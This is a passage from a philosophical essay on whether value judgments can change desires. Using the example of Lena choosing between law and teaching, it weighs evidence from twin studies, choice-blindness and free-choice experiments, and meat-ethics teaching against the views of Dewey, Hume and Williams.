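Suppose sociability correlates at 0.46 between identical twins and at 0.23 between fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.46 − 0.23) = 0.46, so genetic differences account for 46% of the variation. Growing up in the same home would account for none of it, because in this model the effect of a shared home is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one, or 2 × 0.23 − 0.46 = 0. The remaining 54% would come from everything else.

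Real estimates are similar. *Heritability of personality* (2015), a meta-analysis with more than 100,000 participants, found an average heritability of 40%. Twin studies gave 47%, but family and adoption studies gave only 22%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method. In *Personality Genomics*, Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) report that twin and family studies usually find heritability of 30–60%, and that growing up in the same household typically does not make people more alike in personality.

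Twin estimates depend partly on the assumption that identical and fraternal twins share their environments to the same extent. In studies that measure DNA directly, which do not need this assumption, common genetic variants account for only about 10% of the variation in personality traits, partly because these studies miss rare variants and often use short, unreliable questionnaires. But this smaller effect seems to be real. Siblings inherit their parents' gene variants at random, as if assigned in an experiment, and Schwaba and colleagues report that for the main personality traits, comparing siblings gives much the same results as comparing strangers.

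These findings count against Dewey's claim about "almost any disposition". People differ from birth in how readily they become anxious, sociable or hot-tempered, so some of Lena's four personalities may be much harder for her to reach than others. The findings about shared homes also pose a problem for Dewey, who thought parents' responses do much to form a child's desires. He can reply that parents respond differently to different children, and that the families in a study usually share most of their customs, so comparing them shows little about the effects of those customs.

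Heritability is the proportion of the differences in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences, so it does not show how much of Lena's own temper comes from her genes. It also changes when the population's circumstances change. In the simplest version, it is the genetic variance divided by the total variance. If genes contribute 4 units of variance in temper and circumstances contribute 6, heritability is 4/10, or 40%. Suppose the government then makes all schools alike, and the variance from circumstances falls to 2. Heritability rises to 4/6, or 67%, although nobody's genes have changed. Even then, a new kind of school might calm everyone down.

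The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that researchers should look instead at norms of reaction, which are graphs of how organisms with a given genotype turn out in different environments. Experimenters can draw such graphs for fruit-fly larvae raised at different temperatures. They can't draw one for Lena, because they would have to raise several copies of her and send some to court and others to the classroom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus among philosophers of biology that heritability estimates are misleading about genetic causes, though a few, notably Neven Sesardic, defend them. The sibling comparisons give Sesardic's side some support, because they make it hard to dismiss the genetic effect as an accident of family background, but they don't show what any one person could have become.

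Genes may also act through the choices people make. Tall, athletic children get more basketball coaching, which improves their play, so an estimate that attributes their skill entirely to genes leaves out the coaching. Schwaba and colleagues describe a similar pattern in personality. People whose genes are associated with openness to experience tend to move to cosmopolitan neighbourhoods by midlife, and living there may make them more open still. Some of these people presumably thought about where to live. A trait can therefore be heritable even if people develop it partly through their own judgments about what is worth doing.

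Besides, psychologists who measure heritability mostly study traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness, and not people's purposes or principles. Lena the trial lawyer and Lena the teacher could give identical answers to a questionnaire about how organised, talkative and irritable they are, while wanting quite different things. (Whether adults can deliberately change the traits themselves is a question for experiments.)

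Twin studies also provide the best evidence that similar native drives can lead to different selves. Identical twins who grow up together have the same genes and the same parents, yet they still differ considerably in personality. We should not attribute all of this difference to freedom or reflection. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* points out that the "non-shared environment" also includes measurement error, mutations that arise after conception and other random processes. Those mutations and random processes might even give twins slightly different drives. But it would be surprising if error and chance explained all of the difference, and if they don't, people with very similar native drives can develop different personalities.

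### Needs that every life must meet

Native drives would still leave several personalities possible even if some of them were bad for anyone who had them. Dewey thought that people have some constant needs. According to the Blog of the APA's *Loneliness and Human Nature* (2025), he listed several in a 1938 essay, including food and drink, movement, companionship, the exercise of one's powers, and cooperation with other people. He also wrote in an encyclopedia entry that there are surely some limits to how far human nature can change, and that people must discover them by experiment. The philosopher Martin Hollis found this remark at odds with much of Dewey's work, since Dewey had questioned throughout his long career whether human nature is fixed. But the two positions are compatible, because a need for companionship can be permanent without determining whose company a person will want.

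Needs of this kind are enough to refute neutrality as a general claim. If Lena became a recluse who admired nobody and let nobody admire her, she would probably suffer for it because of her drives. James could imagine no crueller punishment than being turned loose in society and noticed by nobody. Dewey's account of suppression also counts against neutrality. *Human Nature and Conduct* says that a drive can explode, become part of some lasting activity, or be suppressed and do hidden damage. In the second case, a gust of anger may turn into a settled determination to remedy an injustice. Dewey called this the normal or desirable outcome, so he was using facts about drives to rank ways of organising them.

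He was more confident than his evidence justified. He argued that people can no more abolish psychic energy than physical energy, which is only an analogy, and he cited the loose morals that followed Puritan rule in England and the drinking of labourers with monotonous jobs. But one can drop the theory of psychic energy and still believe that some ways of life make people miserable by frustrating their drives.

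But these needs do not favour any of Lena's four personalities. The trial lawyer, the reformer, the lawyer in a small practice and the teacher can all eat, move about, use their abilities and enjoy other people's company. Any of them whose work leaves some energies unused can join a choir or an amateur theatre. Dewey considered play and art moral necessities because he thought that even the best occupations leave some drives without an outlet.

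### The Aristotelian ranking

An Aristotelian goes further and holds that some ways of organising the drives are better for human beings, even when the others leave nobody ill or lonely. On this view, we can judge a human life much as we judge a plant, by how well it does what members of its kind do. Human beings are social animals who can reason, so they live well when reason guides their passions and they take part in a community. Philippa Foot, a modern defender of the approach, compared a person who lacks the virtues to a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt. Such a wolf is defective as a wolf, even if it is comfortable.

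In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle praised the person who gets angry with the right people, for the right reasons and for the right length of time. He criticised people who never get angry as well as those who do so too easily. By this standard, if Lena becomes a trial lawyer, it is better for her to be indignant at a policeman who lied than to despise every opposing counsel. If she becomes a teacher, she should be angry with a bully, not with a child who is slow to read.

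One objection is that human beings also characteristically form factions, enjoy humiliating rivals and exclude strangers. An Aristotelian has to explain why cooperation is the proper development of human nature and cruelty is a defect. If he selects cooperation because it is better, he has used a value judgment to decide which facts about human nature matter. Dewey made a similar complaint about people who credit human nature with the institutions they like and blame the others on some devil. He thought that the same fears, angers, loves and hates play a part in even the most opposed institutions.

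The Aristotelian can reply that his argument rests on what people need, not just on what they do. Human children are helpless for years and adults depend on one another all their lives, so people need honesty and fairness in a way that they do not need contempt. This is a good reply, and it explains why nearly every community has to teach some restraint. It works less well against a ruthless person who lives comfortably off everyone else's restraint. To criticise her, we have to consider the needs of the people she exploits, which are not facts about her own drives.

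Even if the Aristotelian is right about all this, he can't rank every life against every other. He can say that an indignant advocate is better than a contemptuous one, and that a patient teacher is better than a spiteful one. But both the advocate and the teacher can be brave, fair and good-tempered, and both take part in a community. The idea of a good human life doesn't imply that an honest advocate in the city is better or worse than a patient teacher at home.

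### How much remains open

Plurality is therefore probably true of most people, although the range of personalities open to each person varies and is narrower than Dewey sometimes suggested. Neutrality is false as a general claim, because a person's drives make some lives worse for her than others, but it is plausible for particular pairs of lives, including the two Lena is considering. The case for arbitrariness is very weak, because even if Lena's drives favour neither life, she may have other grounds for choosing between them.

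This refutes anyone who hopes to work out from human nature alone what a person should want, but it helps James and Dewey less against most desire-first philosophers, who start from a person's present desires. At twenty-two, Lena no longer has a general drive towards attachment that could settle on anybody. She loves a particular brother, misses a particular kitchen, and has had years of practice at winning arguments. Dewey himself insisted that habits are harder to change than native drives.

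So a desire-first philosopher can accept that Lena, as an infant, could have become any of four people, and add that what happened in the twenty-two years since has settled which one. If her love for her family now outweighs everything else she wants, she can only become the teacher, unless her judgment about which life is worth living can change what she wants.

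## What do experiments show about judgments changing desires?

Psychologists have often shown that people's actions can change what they want, but it is harder to show that a *judgment* caused the change. Suppose Lena accepts a place at a city law firm and finds, a month later, that teaching appeals to her less than it did. She may have thought about both careers, concluded that advocacy was more worth doing, and so come to want it more. Or accepting the place may itself have changed her feelings, as it might have even if she had decided by tossing a coin. The self-formation view requires that judgments change desires, but most of the best-controlled experiments study the effect of making a choice.

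### Choosing between similar things

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced a test now called the free-choice paradigm. People rate a set of items, such as records or posters, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They typically rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists explained this "spreading" by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes conflict with one another or with what they have done. On this account, someone who has turned down a poster she liked can ease the discomfort by deciding that it was dull.

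Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Lena's real liking for a Monet is 6.5 out of 10 and for a Van Gogh 7.5. Her ratings vary a little from day to day, and this morning she gives both a 7. Asked to choose, she will probably take the Van Gogh. When she rates them again, her ratings will, on average, return to 6.5 and 7.5. The gap has grown from 0 to 1, and a researcher would conclude that choosing had changed her taste, even though she preferred the Van Gogh all along.

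Comparing choosers with people who made no choice did not solve the problem. About a quarter of choosers pick the item they had ranked lower, and researchers usually left these choosers out of the comparison. The researchers could not do the same in the other group, because they did not know who would have picked the lower-ranked item.

Chen and Risen tested their argument on 80 students at the University of Chicago, who ranked fifteen postcard-sized art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose afterwards. In the first group, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. In the second they moved apart by 1.75 places, although these students had not yet made the choice and did not know they would be asked to. So about four-fifths of the apparent effect was there without any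 choice to cause it. The remaining 0.45 places could easily have been chance, but with only 40 people in each group the experiment could also have missed a real effect of moderate size. (Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that it is incorrect as stated, though they recover a version of it. The experiment does not depend on the proof.)

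Researchers have since found ways around the problem. In one experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen actually showed only meaningless strings of letters, so their choices could not reveal any preference. They still came to like the destinations they thought they had chosen, but their liking did not change in this way when a computer chose for them.

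Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four studies that dealt with the objection and found a Cohen's *d* of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found a *d* of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no sign that the effect came from journals publishing only successful studies. If individual results follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.40 means that a random person who has chosen will show a bigger shift than a random person in the comparison group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no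 effect.

Choosing seems to change preferences modestly, but not in every setting. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) used lotteries with real money, such as one that paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first chose between each of eight test lotteries and a plainly worse one, and so picked the test lottery. Others chose between each test lottery and a plainly better one, and so rejected it. Everyone then chose between each test lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Participants who had earlier chosen the test lotteries picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had rejected them. The analysis covered 586 people, enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect.

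The first choices in this experiment involved no sacrifice, so the result does not contradict the studies of difficult choices. But it does show that choosing something does not always make a person want it more. One possible explanation is that a destination known only by its name leaves more to the imagination than a sum such as £4.70. That would fit Dewey's view that wants become definite in the course of choosing, but the experiment did not compare vague options with precise ones.

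None of this requires a judgment about what is worth wanting. The people who "chose" between strings of letters could not have weighed the merits of the two destinations, because they did not know what they were. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments on choice-induced preference with 189 infants too young to talk. If an infant likes a toy less because she did not pick it, she has not concluded that the toy is not worth wanting.

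There is also some doubt about dissonance theory. In another of its standard experiments, people write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that those who feel they wrote it freely will shift their opinion towards the essay. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) defends a replication that did not find this effect and argues that much of the wider literature relies on samples that are too small. This makes the usual explanation of the corrected free-choice studies less secure, though it does not refute the studies themselves.

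A different explanation would bring the free-choice results closer to Dewey's view. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, suggest that preferences may change during a difficult choice rather than after it. For example, someone rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both are tasty. She can't choose between them on taste, so she thinks about health and takes the orange. She is still thinking about health when she rates them again, so she rates the orange higher. Using simulations based on data from 457 people who had rated snacks overall and for pleasure and nutrition, Lee and Pezzulo argue that ordinary models of decision-making can produce spreading in this way.

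This is much like Dewey's view that deliberation gives new weights to old concerns. If it is right, some of the spreading happens because people think about the merits of their options. But the snack-eater presumably cared about her health before anyone offered her an orange. A follower of Hume would say that the choice reminded her of a desire she already had, and the simulations don't show otherwise.

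### Defending answers one never gave

A second group of experiments does involve reasons, though the results don't reflect well on the people who give them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate how far they agreed with twelve moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. The questionnaire was on a trick clipboard. When a participant turned the first page over, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the board and exposed a new set underneath. The participant then had to read aloud and explain some of the statements, including two that now meant the opposite but still had the original rating beside them. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale would now appear to have agreed that it should be permitted.

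Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. At least one reversal was accepted by 69% of participants. Three people who did not know the original ratings read transcripts of the explanations and agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of what they had first said. Participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original rating had been an extreme 1 or 9. People who said they had strong moral views did not notice more often than others, but politically active people did when the statements were about current controversies.

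Hall and colleagues told participants about the trick straight away, so their study could not show whether the new opinions would last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, checked opinions again after a week. Participants marked their views on policies, such as returning Swedish schools to central government control, on a tablet that secretly moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. All participants then had to confirm each answer, and half also had to explain it. Both groups, 140 people in all, accepted about half the changes. Their opinions then moved towards the false answers and were still different a week later. The change was considerably larger among those who had given explanations. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

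Explaining an answer changed people's attitudes more than confirming it did, so in one sense this is evidence that reasoning shapes attitudes. But the participants were looking for reasons to support an answer that the tablet had changed and that they believed was their own, not trying to find out whether the policy was good. Many of them would have argued just as readily for the other side if the tablet had moved the answer the other way. They had skipped the appraisal that Dewey thought a value judgment depends on.

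Some participants may also have noticed the change and been too polite to mention it. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found in three experiments that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable, presumably because it is easier to object when the experimenter seems likely to have made a mistake. Politeness can hardly explain opinions that are still different a week later, but it may mean that fewer people were fooled than the headline figures suggest. The effect also depends on the subject matter. According to Strandberg and colleagues, an earlier study that switched photographs of faces found a change in people's preferences at first but none after a week. Finally, an opinion about who should run the schools is not a desire, and nobody measured whether the participants would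 have acted on theirs.

The experiments give people grounds to doubt their own accounts of their reasons. After ten years in court, Lena may explain fluently that she came to love advocacy because she judged it the better life. She may be right, but people also give fluent explanations of choices they did not make, so her account is poor evidence that her judgment led her to love advocacy.

### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

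A better test would give people arguments about something that matters outside the laboratory and then measure what they do. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer did this in 2020 with university students, some of whom studied the ethics of eating meat while others discussed charitable giving. Those who had studied meat ethics bought less meat on campus afterwards, while the others bought as much as before.

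A replication, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, had a similar result. After students were briefly taught the standard philosophical material, the share of their campus purchases that contained meat fell from 30% to 23%. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which are more likely to be meals than snacks, it fell from 51% to 42%. A separate study by Jalil and colleagues also found a reduction. All three studies took place at universities in southern California. According to the replication, the effect may not extend to other cultures, and there is little good evidence that teaching philosophy affects behaviour in any other way.

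This experiment is the best evidence so far that moral argument can change conduct. It used purchase records, which do not depend on students' memories or their wish to impress a teacher. The researchers assigned each student's subject, so the result cannot be explained by students who were already going off meat choosing to read about it.

But it does not show that a judgment gave anyone a new desire. Suppose three students stop buying burgers. The first used to enjoy them and now finds the thought of them unpleasant. The second wants a burger as much as ever but has decided not to have one. The third has always hated cruelty to animals and has just found out how farmers raise pigs. Sales records would look the same for all three. Only the first has clearly lost a desire, and even she may have lost it through disgust at something she learned, without reaching any conclusion about right and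 wrong. The third is what Hume would have predicted, since the student learned a new fact and acted on a passion that was already there.

If every action needs a desire, the second student must now have one that moves her not to buy the burger. It may be a new wish to avoid taking part in a practice she thinks is wrong, or an old wish to behave decently that the course has led her to apply to what she eats. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know what she wanted before the course began, which receipts don't show.

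A course also contains more than arguments. Students hear their classmates' opinions, want to be consistent in front of them, and may picture the inside of a slaughterhouse for the first time. Any of this could put a student off meat even if the arguments didn't convince her.

### Changing one's own character

Lena might also decide directly that she ought to be calmer or more outgoing, and try to change. Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley reported in 2015 that people who wanted to change one of their traits tended to describe themselves as changing in that direction over sixteen weeks. A much larger trial tested whether a smartphone app called PEACH could help. Its protocol, *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018), describes a randomised design in which the comparison group had to wait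 for the coaching.

The 1,523 adults in the trial each picked a trait to change. About 27% wanted to feel less negative emotion, 26% wanted to be more conscientious, and 25% wanted to be more extraverted. For three months, a chatbot sent them explanations, small tasks and encouragement twice a day. A person who wanted to be more outgoing might have to start a conversation with a stranger. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, those who received the coaching reported greater change in the trait they had picked. The researchers followed them for another three months.

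These were people's descriptions of themselves, so they may be inaccurate. Someone who has spent three months trying to be tidy would like to think it worked, and she may rate herself higher on the questionnaire even if her kitchen is no tidier.

A less obvious but more important limitation is that everyone in the trial, including the people who were waiting, had already decided that change would be good. Only the coaching differed between the groups. The trial therefore shows that practice and encouragement help people become what they want to be, but it cannot show what the decision contributed, because there was no group that had not made it. If anything, the difference between the groups supports Dewey's remark that people cannot remake their habits by willpower alone. Lena may turn to the app because she judges that she should be calmer, but it may be the daily exercises that calm her.

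Traits can also change when nobody has decided to change them. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* describes a meta-analysis of 207 clinical studies in which people's personality traits changed markedly over an average of 24 weeks. They mainly became less neurotic, meaning less prone to anxiety and low mood. Most of the treatments were meant to relieve mental health problems, and the personality changes were a side effect.

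Even if the coaching worked, Lena might become calmer and shout less but still pursue the same cases for the same reasons. The participants also began with a second-order desire to be different, so a defender of the desire-first view can say that they used an app to satisfy that desire.

### Judgments that follow feelings

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that desires and feelings mostly shape judgments, rather than the reverse. In his social intuitionist model, people quickly feel that something is right or wrong and then look for reasons to support that feeling.

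His best-known evidence comes from a study of undergraduates at the University of Virginia. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students considered several situations, including a familiar dilemma about a man who could save his wife's life by stealing. Others were meant to provoke a strong reaction without any harm to justify it, such as drinking juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach, or signing a paper that gave the experimenter one's soul after death. In the most famous, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to repeat it, and feel closer afterwards.

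Most people say that what Julie and Mark did was wrong. When asked why, some mention the risk of deformed children, and the experimenter reminds them that the couple used contraception. Others say the relationship will suffer, and the experimenter reminds them that it improved. They eventually run out of reasons but still condemn the couple, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. He concluded that the reasons had never produced the judgment.

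His critics reply that people may not believe the story. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* notes doubts that anyone really sees sibling incest as harmless. An experimenter can say that Julie and Mark came to no harm, but a participant may reasonably think that they took a foolish risk and were lucky. Her judgment would then rest on a good reason, which the experimenter has told her to disregard. Edward Royzman and others have similarly argued that people who seem dumbfounded are applying ordinary moral principles.

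Dumbfounding appears to be widespread. *Just wrong?* reports it in a Chinese sample, an Indian sample, and a mixed sample mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, and presents this as a further challenge to the critics. It also cites earlier work in which concern about harm did not adequately explain people's answers. But these results do not settle whether people who run out of reasons had any to begin with. A good chess player may see that a move is bad without being able to explain why, even though she learned to recognize such moves through years of study.

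*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* offers a simpler explanation of dumbfounding. People learn that incest and cannibalism are wrong without ever discussing why, because the subjects are taboo, so they have had no practice in defending the judgment. If this is right, dumbfounding should be common for taboos and rare for subjects that people argue about. The Virginia researchers had expected the students to reason calmly about the man who might steal to save his wife. Lena's choice of career is more like that dilemma than like the cockroach, since she and her friends have talked about it for months.

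The choice-blindness experiments pose problems for both sides. Hall and colleagues thought the results supported Haidt's claim that people make up their arguments afterwards. But they also asked why, if people have strong moral intuitions, so many participants failed to feel that anything was wrong with a statement they had just rejected. For example, a participant who reads aloud that the government should monitor her e-mail, and cheerfully defends it, is not acting on a gut feeling against surveillance.

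Feelings can also affect judgments more slowly. In motivated reasoning, a person's wish to reach a certain conclusion influences which evidence she looks for and how hard she questions it. If Lena already longs for the city, she may dismiss a barrister's complaints about the hours as exaggeration but believe a teacher's. She would then judge advocacy more worthwhile *because* she wanted it. It is therefore very hard to learn anything from the fact that people's desires usually agree with their value judgments, since either could have caused the other, or each could have strengthened the other over many years.

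Haidt's evidence is compatible with the self-formation view, at least in its modest form. Dewey agreed that people like and dislike things before they reflect and mostly judge out of habit. The view is wrong only if reflection never changes these reactions, and an experiment on verdicts people give within a few minutes cannot show that.

### What a decisive experiment would measure

A decisive experiment would have to separate the effect of a reasoned judgment from the effects of information, persuasion, and simply making a choice. Suppose researchers recruit 500 people who have never given much thought to gardening and randomly divide them into five groups. One group gets nothing. The other four learn the same facts about a neglected public garden nearby, and one of these groups gets only the facts. Another also makes a blind choice, like the one between holiday destinations, and so believes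 it has picked the garden over some other project. The last two groups each hear a different argument that tending the garden is worth doing for its own sake. The arguments are equally vivid and confident, but one is sound and the other has a flaw that a careful listener would spot. Six months later, the researchers count the hours each person has worked in the garden.

| What the group received | Average hours in the garden |
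|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Facts | 5 |
| Facts and a blind choice | 6 |
| Facts and a flawed argument | 6 |
| Facts and a sound argument | 9 |

In this example, the facts add 2 hours, as expected. Choosing blindly adds 1 more, and so does a flawed argument. The important comparison is between the last two groups. Both heard an eloquent case for the same conclusion, so the extra 3 hours must come from the quality of the reasons. If the two groups had worked equally long, eloquence would appear to explain the argument's whole effect.

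Hours measure only conduct, and the students who stopped buying burgers show why that is not enough. The researchers would also have to find out whether people had come to *want* to work in the garden. They could ask how much someone would mind if the council closed it, and check whether she still goes when it rains and nobody is counting her hours. They would need to record her judgments separately, and several times, to see whether she concluded that the garden was worth tending before or after she came to care about it.

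They could also give half of the last group a strong objection to the argument after six months. If the judgment still sustained the desire, people who accepted the objection should begin to lose interest. If they went on weeding as happily as before, the desire would no longer depend on the judgment, though the judgment might have started it. Dewey would expect some persistence, since a habit can outlast the reasons for it.

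Finally, the researchers would have to measure what each person wanted at the start. The desire-first view predicts that anyone who comes to care about the garden already had some desire that the facts or the argument connected with it, such as a love of flowers or a wish for company. If those earlier desires perfectly predicted who would change, the judgment would add nothing to the explanation. The self-formation view would gain the evidence it now lacks if people with the same earlier desires and the same facts came to want different things depending on how good an argument they had heard.

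A follower of Hume could still say that the questionnaires missed a desire, perhaps a general wish to do whatever is worth doing. Most people probably have one, and Lena certainly does, since she is taking so long to decide. But she has this wish whichever career she is considering, and she can't use it to work out which one is worth doing.

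## Can practical reason do more than serve existing desires?

Hume recognised something close to Lena's general wish to do whatever is worth doing. He listed among the calm passions a "general appetite to good, and aversion to evil, consider'd merely as such", though by good and evil he mostly meant pleasure and pain. Lena can't choose a career on the basis of such a general wish alone. If she ends up wanting one particular career, something must have made her wish more definite. On Hume's view, reasoning can help with this only by helping her discover facts about things she already cares about.

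### Why Hume thought reason could not move anyone

Hume held that people reason either by comparing ideas, as in mathematics, or by learning from experience what causes what. He argued that neither kind of reasoning moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and without some such aim the total would not interest him. Likewise, the fact that a train leaves for the city at 7:40 will affect what Lena does only if she cares about getting to the city or avoiding it.

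From this he inferred that reason can't hold anyone back either, because only an impulse can stop another impulse. To restrain Lena's temper, reason would have to supply an impulse of its own, and that impulse could have moved her to act even if she had not been angry. Since reason has no impulse to supply, some other passion must be restraining her temper whenever she seems to master it by reasoning.

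Hume also argued that reason can't correct a passion, because reason can only correct falsehoods and a passion can't be false. A belief can be false because it represents something, but he claimed that a passion represents nothing. Being angry, in his view, no more refers to anything beyond oneself than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. He therefore thought it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

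The comparison with height is hard to accept, because people are angry at someone for something, but Hume's followers don't need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives the example of someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday. When she notices that she has not yet gone, she goes shopping rather than abandoning the intention the way she would abandon a belief that turned out to be false. People change their beliefs to fit the world but change the world to fit their intentions, so it is unclear how evidence could show an intention to be mistaken.

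The argument about the two kinds of reasoning has a bigger gap, since it works only if there is no third kind. Hume's opponents think that people also reason about what is worth doing, and that beliefs respond to reasons without any help from desire. When Lena sees wet umbrellas in the hall, she concludes that it is raining, and nobody thinks she first needed a desire to believe what the evidence supports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these opponents ask why intentions should not respond to judgments about reasons in the same way. A follower of Hume will answer that intentions are too different from beliefs, but that is what the two sides dispute.

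The popular view that reason only finds means to ends faces a difficulty. Someone who intends to become a barrister and knows that she must pass an examination to do so is irrational if she neither sits it nor gives up her plan. That is true whether or not she wants to be consistent, so at least one requirement of reason seems not to depend on her desires, though some scholars think that Hume would have rejected even this one. But she could meet the requirement by dropping her plan, so it does not by itself show that she has a reason to sit the examination. The desire-first view needs something more to show that desires give people reasons.

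### Williams on internal reasons

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams distinguished two interpretations of "Lena has a reason to move to the city". On the internal interpretation, the statement is true only if moving would serve one of her motives, while on the external interpretation it could be true whatever her motives were. Williams argued that external statements are false, incoherent, or misleading ways of saying something else.

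Williams began by improving the crude theory that a person has a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of her desires. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. Williams therefore ruled out desires that depend on false beliefs, and false beliefs about what would satisfy a desire. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If the law firm Lena plans to join is about to collapse, she has a reason to stay away even before she hears the news.

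Williams also counted a person's loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways among her motives, as well as her appetites. Lena's indignation at unfairness belongs among her motives just as much as her wish for a good salary.

Williams also took a broad view of deliberation. On his account, Lena reasons practically when she looks for the most convenient or pleasant way to get what she wants, or considers whether she could teach for some years and practise law later. Merely discovering what would cause what is not enough. She also reasons practically when she asks which of two conflicting concerns matters more to her, and Williams denied that the two must be different amounts of the same thing. She can lose a desire by imagining more concretely what satisfying it would be like, and imagination can also give her new desires. For this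 reason he warned against thinking of a person's motives as "statically given".

This is close to Dewey's account of rehearsing a choice in imagination. Williams excluded only reasons that a person could not reach in any such way from her existing motives. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insist that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family still insist that he should join when they learn that nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist.

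Williams's argument against external reasons starts from the idea that a reason must be able to explain someone's action. An external reason for Owen to enlist was supposed to exist even while he had no motive to enlist, so its existence alone could not explain his enlisting. He would first have to believe he had the reason and be moved by that belief. He would also have to reach the belief by deliberating correctly, because his family's rhetoric might move him even if they were wrong. But if he deliberates from motives he already has, he had an internal reason all along, and Williams could not see how reasoning could produce a new motive without starting from existing ones.

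One might reply that every rational person is generally disposed to do what he believes he has reason to do, so Owen would have a motive as soon as he believed his family. Williams answered that this only postpones the problem, because we still don't know *what* Owen would believe in believing he had a reason. His opponents can refuse to analyse this belief further. They can say Owen would believe that the family tradition counts in favour of enlisting, and that people understand "counts in favour" well enough when they talk about evidence. This keeps external reasons possible but doesn't show that Owen has one.

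Williams thought we could still criticize a person who lacked the right motives, and truthfully call him cruel, selfish or imprudent. But he called it "bluff" to suggest that such a person must also be irrational.

Williams admitted that there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, and thought a theory of practical reasoning should preserve this vagueness. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* argues that his view fails on its own terms, because it depends on the idea of a rationally sound route from a person's motives to an action. This idea does cause trouble, whether or not the standards of soundness come from Lena's own motives. If they do, she could deliberate soundly while ignoring consistency, provided she did not care about it. If they apply to her whatever she cares about, her reasons depend partly on something other than her motives.

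Even if Williams was right about internal reasons, his condition does not settle Lena's choice, and her motives may not settle it either. She wants regard and loves her family, so she has internal reasons both to go and to stay. Williams said explicitly that having a reason to do something does not mean having most reason to do it.

### Making an end more definite

Williams allowed that deliberation can include working out what would make for an entertaining evening, given that one wants to be entertained. Philosophers call this specification. It makes a vague end more definite instead of finding a means to it. Williams credited Aurel Kolnai with the point that discovering a means is not in itself practical reasoning. Kolnai called his essay on the subject *Deliberation Is of Ends*, a title that contradicts Aristotle's remark that people deliberate not about ends but about what contributes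 to them.

David Wiggins, another British philosopher, thought Aristotle's remark was less restrictive than it sounds. A cloak contributes to warmth as a means, but something can also contribute to an end by being part of what it is to achieve that end. Someone who wants a satisfying profession may know all about salaries and training and still have to work out what would count as satisfying. Cammack, in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, objects that Aristotle meant the remark literally. On her reading, he thought people can reflect on their ends in other ways but cannot deliberate about them, because those ends are set by nature rather than chosen by individuals. If she is right, Aristotle gives Dewey little support, but people might still reason in the way Wiggins described.

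In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) defined specification as a relation between two ends or norms, distinct from deducing what to do from a rule and from finding a means to an end. Specification is possible because ordinary ends are not absolute. Someone who aims to help her family does not aim to help them in every possible action, so she can add qualifications to that end without contradicting herself. In the chapter *Ultimate ends*, Richardson tries to show by examples that people can rationally specify, and even adopt, an end that they pursue solely for its own sake.

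Suppose Lena wants to do right by her family. Her father needs regular hospital treatment, her brother is falling behind at school, and her parents have trouble with the mortgage. She thinks of two things that doing right by them might mean:

- **Presence:** sharing their daily life, which would include driving her father to the hospital and sitting with her brother while he does his homework.
- **Security:** making sure that they never lose the house or go without treatment for lack of money, and coming home in an emergency.

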